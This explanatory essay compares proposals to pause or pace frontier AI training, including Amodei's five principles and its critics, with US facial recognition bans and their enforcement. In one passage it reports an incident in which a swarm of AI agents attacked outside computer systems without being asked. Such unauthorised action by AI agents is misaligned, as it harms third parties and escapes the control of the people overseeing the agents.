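Some AI safety advocates thought the 2023 pause letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign it for that reason and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI has since drafted a treaty for such a halt. PauseAI, a campaign group with branches in more than 15 countries, wants a binding international pause on advanced general-purpose AI. The group would back another measure if it prevented catastrophe better, but thinks a movement needs one clear demand.

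The companies have preferred conditional promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined levels of dangerous capability and committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

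A company's promise to stop development under certain conditions is a pause that has not started, so it needs a trigger as well as an exit condition. The company usually decides whether each has been met, and it can also rewrite the promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world might become less safe.

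### Amodei's case for a slower pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models without halting training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

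Two developments changed Amodei's view of slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

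Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

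In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. In a longer version, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but added that Anthropic was winning that competition. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down, even if a slowdown would also protect its lead.

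The sequel, which Amodei (2026) published on 30 November as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly meets Karpf's first objection by asking for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company's defection could endanger the public. The proposed law would rest on five principles:

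1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
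3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law slows the advance of capabilities across the industry. As Ortutay reported, this includes blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The newest idea is Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He regards self-improvement as a matter of degree, from models that write code for filtering data to models that build their successors without human involvement. He would still allow AI assistance, but a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in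 new essay* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

The waiting period makes each round of self-improvement take longer. Whether it applies depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Under Amodei's plan, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied with it would still be liable for harm. To keep China from catching up, he would combine the domestic rules with chip export controls, limits on remote access to data centres, and better security for the companies' models.

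Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons, such as the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states, explain why he doesn't want one but don't show that governments couldn't impose one. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible.

Amodei's proposal is also closer to a pause than his language suggests. Under the second and fifth principles, a regulator could halt a training run until the company had made its model safer, which is a moratorium with an exit condition. The main difference is that Amodei would let development continue unless a regulator blocked a particular model, while pause advocates would stop it until someone showed it was safe to continue.

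### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, responded on 1 December with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In it, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but disagreed with it on two large questions.

One disagreement is over how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so if only American companies slowed down, they would lose their lead before the safety work was done.

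The other disagreement is about when to stop. The group wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Its position is less absolute than it may first appear, because if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

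On the five principles, Lifland fully supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also supports the government's power to block models. He doubts that an orderly administrative process could avoid contested judgment calls, because nobody yet has a good science of measuring the risks, but he trusts companies to make those calls even less.

He likes the waiting period too, but wants a longer one. The group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes the rule applies to every small model improvement. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay, during which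 other research continues, has an effect of only two or three days.

These figures are medians from wide distributions produced by the group's own model of AI progress. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any single figure. If AI research drives progress, a rule that slows the research should slow progress more than a late start to one training run would.

The sharpest disagreement is over the fifth principle. Westover's companion piece, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), criticises any system that lets a company proceed once it has persuaded auditors that a model is safe. He compares such a system to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal the recipe for a dangerous model before the company submits anything to the auditors.

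Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

The group prefers limits that don't depend on such judgments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

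Other AI safety advocates have criticised Amodei's strategy as a whole. He hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and competitors copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to do the same, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability.

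Criticism also comes from the opposite side. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, but complains that no one knows what it means in practice. Amodei's five principles are more specific than most proposals, but the fifth lacks thresholds.

### Do partial rules lead to a ban or prevent one?

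Reformists and abolitionists often want the same first step but disagree about what it will lead to. A warrant requirement might get legislators used to restricting facial recognition, or it might make the technology respectable enough that they lose interest in a ban.

The record on facial recognition is mixed. In Massachusetts, the compromise replaced a near-ban that the legislature had already passed, and the commission it created recommended stricter rules. That outcome fits the reformist view better than the abolitionist one. But Garvie worked on rules earlier and still called for a moratorium later. Two cases are too few to show which pattern is more common, and the Massachusetts legislature might never have overcome the governor's opposition.

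The AI Futures Project takes both positions, depending on the rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with domestic regulation and then trying to expand it into international coordination. American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. Similarly, Larsen and Dean argue that if companies voluntarily publish audited accounts of their computing power, a later law could build on a tested system. Westover, by contrast, expects safety certificates to protect companies from stronger regulation.

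These positions are compatible. A limit on computing power restricts a company from the first day and creates records that a stricter rule could use, whereas a certificate gives the company permission to continue and something to show its critics. Abolitionists make a similar objection to accuracy audits of facial recognition, and this seems to be the strongest parallel between the two disputes. The objection is weaker against warrants or waiting periods, which restrict what people may do even when the software passes every test.

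### What would change their minds

For a reformist on facial recognition, the relevant evidence includes error rates for different groups, the number of wrongful arrests after police adopt stricter rules, and the crimes that searches help to solve. None of this would satisfy Hartzog and Selinger, but their argument implies that permitted uses will spread. If a state limited searches to murder and kidnapping and kept that limit for 20 years, that would be evidence against their argument, while steady expansion from murder to shoplifting would be evidence against the reformists.

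On frontier AI, both sides cite the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. It helped convince Amodei that companies should slow down, and Westover lists it, along with security lapses at the companies, as sufficient evidence that development at full speed is already unsafe. The two sides disagree about how well researchers can measure danger. Amodei is willing to rely on tests, evaluators and thresholds while the science improves, but the AI Futures Project wants limits in place before that science matures. A good record of tests predicting how models behave after release would strengthen Amodei's case, while a serious incident involving a model that had passed its tests would strengthen the AI Futures Project's.

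### Purpose and timing

Abolitionists in the facial recognition and frontier training debates ultimately want different things. Hartzog, Selinger and Stark object to what facial recognition is for, so further research would not satisfy them. Most people who want frontier training stopped object to its timing. The AI Futures Project, PauseAI and Ralston (2026) all ask for a moratorium rather than a ban. The AI Futures Project wants to prevent dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, and PauseAI's demand has a similar condition. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI researchers to abandon their work, Ralston says a pause would give people time to find out whether, and under what conditions, they could safely continue.

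The value of a compromise depends on why someone supports a ban or pause. Someone who wants more time gains something from even a two-month delay if researchers use it, but someone who objects to face surveillance gains much less from a law that makes the police wait two months before switching on the cameras.

Pause advocates, unlike facial recognition abolitionists, must also explain how development would start again. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, since people would not forget about such a useful technology, and considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagrees, arguing that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, and that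 never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

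## Who has the right to decide: council votes and expert appeals

Stopping frontier training for years, or continuing it at some risk of extinction, will affect billions of people who took no part in the choice. A ban on police face searches affects fewer people but raises the same problem, because some residents want the searches and will have to do without them. Critics of a training pause or a face search ban therefore often object to who is deciding, whatever they think of the decision itself.

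Their argument is about legitimacy. A prohibition takes a freedom away from some people in order to protect others. Those who think it is a mistake need some reason to comply anyway, and "it's the right policy" won't do, since that is exactly what they dispute. The reason has to come from how the decision came about. People usually appeal to one or more of four grounds:

- An elected body voted for the prohibition, and voters can replace its members.
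- The people it affects had a hearing first.
- It rests on sound knowledge of the technology and its effects.
- Someone can reverse it if it turns out badly.

A panel of experts can be right without having any authority, even when a council votes for something foolish. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that someone should be in charge because they know best.

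### How surveillance-oversight ordinances work

San Francisco banned face surveillance in a wider ordinance on how the city acquires any surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers or drones. Without a law like this, a police department can buy a tool and the council may find out later, if at all. Under the ordinance, a department that wants a new tool must write a report on its likely effects and a policy on who may use it, for what purpose, and how long the city keeps the data. A city committee considers both at a public hearing and makes a recommendation. Then the Board of Supervisors, the elected council, votes. The department needs the board's approval before it seeks money for the tool, acquires it, or puts a tool it already owns to a new use. It must then report on the tool every year. There is an exception for emergencies.

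The coalition behind the law welcomed it for giving the community "a seat at the table", according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The coalition included groups for immigrants, homeless people and racial minorities, who have good reason to expect more police attention than most. It was also politically broad, including both the local Democratic Socialists and the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power. None of the listed groups mainly represents crime victims, who also have a stake in the law, though anyone can comment at the city's hearings.

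When San Francisco created an approval procedure that lets the police argue for each new tool, it excluded facial recognition by banning it in advance. Supporters of the ban can answer that it went through a public vote and that the board can amend it.

### The authority of a council ban

A council ban does well on three of the four grounds. Elected people vote for it, residents can speak beforehand, and a later majority can repeal it at an ordinary meeting. It does worse on the fourth, knowledge. Supporters in Boston, for instance, relied on error rates from *Gender Shades*, which had not tested whether software can identify anyone. That is a problem for a ban based on error rates, but it matters much less for the Somerville council's objection to tracking people in public, because a councillor is as qualified as an engineer to judge what kind of city people want to live in.

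A council's ban binds only its own agencies, so shops and neighbouring towns can go on scanning faces. That is a fair objection to how much the ban achieves, but it hardly counts against the council's right to pass it. The ban affects roughly the same people who elect the council, so most of those who lose the technology's benefits can vote on the matter.

Critics also worry that councils follow passing moods. Boston passed its ban in June 2020, a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. San Francisco's board voted in November 2022 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme emergencies, and reversed itself a week later after protests. In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the oversight procedure to allow police to try a new surveillance tool for up to a year before seeking the board's approval.

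A council that can be persuaded to reverse a decision within a week does look fickle, but it's hard to prevent this without also making its mistakes slower to correct. The worry would be more serious if a council's choice were difficult to undo.

### The authority of an expert appeal

The main weakness of a pause requested by scientists or company staff is that nobody elected the signatories, and most of the people it would affect had no chance to comment on the text. Election and public comment are the council's main strengths.

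The signatories' claim to a say in the decision rests mainly on their knowledge. Employees of AI companies see tests and incidents that outsiders learn about months later, or never. That is a good reason to listen to them, but the effects of a pause also depend on Chinese policy, investment and medical research, and people who train neural networks have no special knowledge of those.

Supporters of a pause argue that it is easy to reverse, because developers can start training again, while nobody can undo a catastrophe or recall a model once thieves have copied it. Opponents reply that the United States might never regain a lead it gave up to China, and that the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment AI would have found are also permanent. Each side can therefore call the other's policy irreversible. Which description is more accurate depends on how likely a catastrophe is, so people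 who disagree about that risk can't settle the matter by appealing to reversibility.

Some signatories also have commercial interests, as Musk did in 2023. This is a reason to check their evidence rather than ignore it. Ordinary employees probably have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, since many hold shares that would lose value unless the slowdown protected their employer's lead.

When scientists outside the companies sign a letter, they are only making a request, and a legislature would decide whether to act on it. This is the usual reply to objections about who has the right to decide, but it is less convincing for the heads of the companies, who can stop training without asking anyone. The coordinated slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed in September 2026 would not need a vote by any elected body. Competition authorities are also normally suspicious of rivals who agree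 to limit what they produce.

Legislators have taken up a letter at least once. Three years after the 2023 pause letter, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited it when they proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). They wanted to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Their bill was unlikely to advance in that Congress, according to Portuondo and Davidson's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* (2026).

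Congress has been slow to act on AI. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that in September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. But the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The new Congress has more appetite for regulation, but a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes that constraint as a chance for narrower rules. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years will not find it very reassuring that a legislature would decide, but the delay doesn't give the signatories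 any authority of their own.

Advocates of a pause also point out that nobody elected the companies. Sanders made this argument about "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". People don't need anyone's vote to run a lawful business, but that freedom has limits when the business endangers others, which is why a company needs a licence to build a nuclear reactor but not to open a bakery. If frontier training is dangerous in that way, the companies need public permission as much as the signatories do; otherwise, they don't. Either way, the argument weakens the companies' claim to decide without strengthening anyone else's.

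A common principle in democratic theory is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken literally, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A pause on frontier training would delay AI's benefits in countries that had no say in it, but continued training also imposes risks on those countries. The principle therefore counts against deciding unilaterally either to pause or to continue.

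### Votes on data centres

Since 2025, elected bodies' decisions have come much closer to frontier training, because they have been voting on the data centres that house its chips. News From The States reported an early local example in St. Charles, Missouri, which stopped new data centre projects in August 2025. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that, a year later, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, and that local officials were well ahead of governors and state legislators.

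Counts of local moratoria vary. A July 2026 Bipartisan Policy Center report found 54, according to S&P Global. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 attempts at moratoria or permanent bans, most of them successful. Most moratoria last 6 to 12 months, to give officials time to study the effects and write permanent rules, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an inventory of local measures.

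In some places voters decided directly. Monterey Park, a city in southern California, banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another public vote can lift the ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres. They went against data centres in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), although some of the measures were only advisory.

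It's hard to ask for more democratic approval than that, but the voters Trapnell describes were worried about water, electricity, noise and land, and weren't necessarily voting to slow down AI. These measures also don't stop a training run, because existing data centres keep operating and a developer can look for a site elsewhere.

Developers are affected too, and some feel they didn't get a fair hearing. One is suing Lordstown, Ohio, over a proposed $3.6 billion data centre. It alleges that the village passed a ban and then a moratorium after the company had filed its plan under the existing rules, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*.

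According to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature, legislators in 15 states introduced data-centre moratorium bills in the 2025–26 session. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, which would have stopped permits for data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026, and its supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

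Mills said she supported a moratorium but objected that the bill had no exemption for a $550 million project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill in 2023 and spent two years arranging a replacement. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all written to her in favour, according to the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Seth Berry, who runs the campaign group Our Power, called the concern about Jay "a pretext" and told News From The States that the group had helped organise nearly 6,880 letters from the public.

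Two of the four grounds conflict here, because the state legislature had the votes but the people closest to the project had clearly taken the other side. A town's wishes seem decisive if the effects stay in the town, but much less so if the data centre raises electricity prices across Maine. Mills argued that this project would avoid raising prices by reusing the mill's electrical infrastructure, so the dispute was partly factual.

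A bill can also fail despite majority support. In Vermont, Governor Phil Scott vetoed a bill that would have regulated large data centres without pausing them. James (2026), a Democratic legislator who supported the bill, recounts in *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto* that the House voted 83 to 52 to override, seven votes too few. By September, one of Scott's deputies was urging Congress to pass such regulations, according to Robinson (2026) in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*.

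New York's governor imposed the first statewide data center moratorium. The legislature had passed a 12-month freeze on permits in early June 2026 (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July because her office thought working through the bill with legislators would take too long, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The bill was still awaiting her decision in September.

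The order suspends state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul described it as lasting about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that it has no fixed deadline and runs until a state department finishes an environmental study. Unelected officials therefore largely control when it ends. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, thought a moratorium was too broad and preferred to judge each application separately and let willing communities go ahead.

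Only the national bill openly connects data centres to the dangers of AI. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop new construction and expansion until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and protect the environment and electricity customers. The moratorium would therefore end through a vote of an elected body, which no letter can offer. But a deadlocked Congress could prolong the moratorium without deciding to.

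The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. Members of Congress would thus set terms for people who cannot vote for them, so the objection that pause letters have worldwide effects also applies to Congress, even though it is elected.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Some members of Congress have tried to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation, which would suspend laws rather than a technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year version from a budget bill. House Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill that November, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from the Center for American Progress, which opposes the idea. That attempt also failed.

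In December President Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) noted of an earlier draft that such an order is much weaker than legislation. Six months later there was no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois legislators had passed a bill, almost unanimously, that would require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

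It is reasonable to argue that states should not make this decision, because a frontier model trained in one state affects all 50 and a national legislature better represents the people at risk. Congress also has the constitutional power to override state law (pre-emption), and if it approved doing so, the decision would have the legitimacy of an elected body's vote. But if Congress blocks state rules without passing its own, the decision falls to the companies rather than to any elected body.

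In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that deals with part of this problem, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years states could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Under that wording a state could not order a pause in frontier training, but it could probably still ban police use of facial recognition, because that is a rule about use.

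Both groups of advocates oppose pre-emption. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* urges legislators to defend states' authority to protect their residents. Bullock (2026), who is mainly concerned with frontier risks, judges the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, known as the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal safety framework yet. But *Congress Should Do Something* still considers the proposal harmful on balance as written, because it would override so many state laws.

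### Who speaks for other countries

Most frontier training takes place in the United States and China, so the governments best placed to stop it answer to a minority of the people it affects. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort, but they addressed their request to the US government.

Other countries had a chance to speak at the United Nations in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) summarises the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for controls on AI for years. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents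 of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Twenty-two countries make up about one in nine of the UN's members, and agreeing that humans should stay in control is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to a pause. Trump's refusal probably matters more in practice, because the United States, with about 4% of the world's population, can veto any binding Security Council resolution.

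On 23 September the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who called for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. The council needed their knowledge, and they were there to advise it, not to vote. The companies' critics might still find it odd that unelected executives got this hearing.

Former leaders of Colombia, Norway, New Zealand, Mongolia and Ireland signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, along with Bengio, Russell, Crawford, Kenya's technology envoy and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. They call for a more inclusive global discussion with an essential role for the UN, but they don't ask for a pause. They also reject the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety.

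Governments would have to agree on a worldwide pause, because it could never be decided by a worldwide election. Those governments would include China's, which does not hold competitive national elections. Supporters would therefore have to defend the pause mostly by pointing to how many countries had a say, the quality of the evidence, and the terms for ending it.

Countries outside the agreement, or waiting for one, could still act alone. Aguirre wants every government to license frontier development, halt recursive self-improvement, and shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A parliament can vote to exclude a product even if its country has no frontier lab to license. A company could ignore the threat of exclusion from a small country's market much more easily than from the European Union's.

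## How US city and state facial recognition bans are enforced and how they have held up

Most American facial recognition bans are city rules for the city's own staff. Cities enforce them by controlling what departments buy, requiring reports and letting residents sue. Nobody monitors what a detective does with a photograph, so a lot depends on how the council worded the ban.

San Francisco, Boston and Portland, Oregon, restrict facial recognition in different ways. San Francisco's rules are in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019). *Report of Committee Chair* (Edwards, 2020) contains the text of Boston's ban and the changes a council committee made before the vote. Portland passed two ordinances in September 2020. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* covers city staff, and its *Prohibit the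 use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* covers businesses in places open to the public.

| Question | San Francisco | Boston | Portland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey? | City departments, though the district attorney and sheriff can exempt themselves in writing | City departments, officials, contractors and vendors | City bureaus, and private businesses in public places |
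| May officers use other people's results? | Only if they receive them unintentionally, without asking, and log them | Yes, as evidence about a specific crime, if nobody at the city produced or requested them | No; a bureau that receives them by accident must stop using them |
| What reports are due? | A yearly report to the supervisors and a yearly audit | None | A report to the council within 60 days of discovering an accidental receipt |
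| Who can sue the city? | Anyone, after giving it 30 days to correct the violation | Anyone, with no waiting period | Anyone injured by a material violation, after the same 30 days |
| Does the ban exclude evidence? | No | Only from proceedings before city bodies | No |

The rules on using other people's facial recognition results have mattered most in practice, because an officer who can't own the software can still email a photograph to someone who does. The first draft of Boston's ban let police use any face surveillance evidence about a specific crime. Edwards's committee limited this to evidence that nobody at the city had produced or requested. A Boston detective can therefore use a name that the FBI sends unprompted, but can't ask for one.

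The penalties are mild. A resident who sues San Francisco or Boston can win a court order and legal fees, but the ordinances provide no damages. Boston can also retrain, suspend or dismiss an employee who breaks the rules. Portland's penalties are heavier for businesses than for its own police. A business that breaks the ban owes an injured person $1,000 a day or actual damages, whichever is greater, while a city bureau faces only a court order.

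Excluding evidence could be a stronger deterrent, since it would give every defence lawyer a reason to look for violations. The City of Somerville (2019) included courts and grand juries in its exclusion clause, which Boston did not. But the clause applies only to bodies under the city's jurisdiction. Criminal trials take place in state courts, so it probably wouldn't keep a facial recognition match out of a trial.

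Portland's rule for its own bureaus is technically a moratorium. It lasts until the city adopts a privacy framework covering the proper use of facial recognition, and the text does not require that framework to keep the prohibition.

### Procurement control

Procurement control enforces a rule by limiting what public bodies may buy, use or obtain from others. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, which voters relaxed for the police in 2024, required departments to get a surveillance tool approved before they sought money for it. The city's purchasing officers could not buy the tool until the Board of Supervisors had set aside funds. The rule also covered loans, donations and grants of any size, although departments could normally accept a grant below $100,000 without the supervisors' approval.

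Enforcing a facial recognition ban through purchasing rules costs a city little because it already employs people to check purchases. An expensive system requires a budget request, a contract and an invoice, and an official can block it at any of those stages without understanding neural networks. The ban therefore needs no special inspectorate, at least for software the city would have to pay for.

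A ban can also affect how a department sets up its software. Boston's police used BriefCam, a program that summarises long video recordings, and an upgrade added facial recognition. The police told Edwards's committee that their licence let them switch it off and keep the other functions. Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported the same assurance but couldn't establish whether the department had installed the new version. The police also told the committee that they didn't use facial recognition because it was unreliable. Boston was therefore banning something its police did not yet depend on, which is much easier than taking away a tool that detectives use every day.

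San Francisco's original ban made no exception for products with built-in facial recognition, such as phones that unlock by scanning their owner's face, so the supervisors amended it seven months later. The San Francisco Administrative Code now lets a department buy such a device if it needs the device for other reasons, can't get one without the feature, and records this in writing beforehand. The department may not use the feature and must certify its compliance every year.

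The amendment may have opened another gap. The code now forbids information obtained from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, that might not cover a match made on another agency's computer. But in January 2021 the police department told officers that they could not use such information from "city or non-city entities" except in very narrow circumstances.

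A purchasing office can do little to enforce a ban when police acquire technology without paying for it. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reported that Milwaukee's police, who were not under a ban, were considering giving a company 2.5 million jail photographs in return for search licences worth $24,000. San Francisco and Portland anticipated such deals and wrote their rules to cover acquisitions without payment. They could not easily have foreseen Track, a Veritone tool that follows people through video by their build, hair, clothes and accessories. Because Track doesn't analyse faces, it falls outside most definitions of facial recognition, even though it can be used for some of the same purposes.

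### Borrowed searches

In early 2021, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reviewed documents for 17 bans and drew on interviews with local officials. Officials in six cities (Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda, Madison, Northampton and Easthampton) acknowledged that police could still get information from facial recognition through third parties.

Cities differed on whether police could use facial recognition run by others. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and software that another government body runs, and one councillor complained as he voted for it that it "does not stop facial recognition". Madison police said they could use results from businesses. Easthampton police said they could use results from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses, and Northampton's police chief thought both were allowed. An ACLU lawyer disagreed, arguing that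 Northampton's law had no exceptions and barred police from spending even staff time on facial recognition.

This review is good evidence of what the laws permit, or what the police think they permit, but it doesn't show how often officers used the gaps in those laws. Even the departments may not know, since a tip can arrive as a name with no explanation of how the sender got it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police can find this difficult to track.

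Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that a 2024 Washington Post review of police documents and emails found that police in Austin, Texas, had asked the police department in neighbouring Leander for face searches 13 times, and that some of the searches led to arrests. Austin bars city employees from using the technology or information obtained from it, with some exceptions. Leander has no such rule, and its police had an account with Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the public internet. Austin officers emailed a Leander officer known for his skill with the software, and he emailed back the results. The city of Austin said it had been unaware of the complaint.

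The Post also found at least five outside searches by San Francisco's police, none of which produced a match.

These workarounds needed a neighbour that could lawfully own the software, and a ban on use in one city leaves many such neighbours. A pause on frontier training would leave fewer ways around it if it bound every developer. A pause in only one country would have much the same problem as a city ban, because a company could try to rent a model trained abroad.

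### San Francisco's own records

Compliance is easiest to check in San Francisco, because its ordinance made the police report on themselves. *Addendum to the Inaugural SFPD Annual Surveillance Report* (Scott and Steeves, 2023) lists the facial recognition searches that officers had requested from outside the department since the ban took effect in July 2019.

In May 2020 a San Francisco officer sent photographs of a robbery suspect to a fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Eight days later an officer sent the centre photographs from another robbery and an assault. In June 2021 an officer asked the centre, and then the police in nearby Daly City, to identify the suspect in a stabbing. All five searches failed. A San Francisco officer eventually recognised the stabbing suspect from an ordinary alert.

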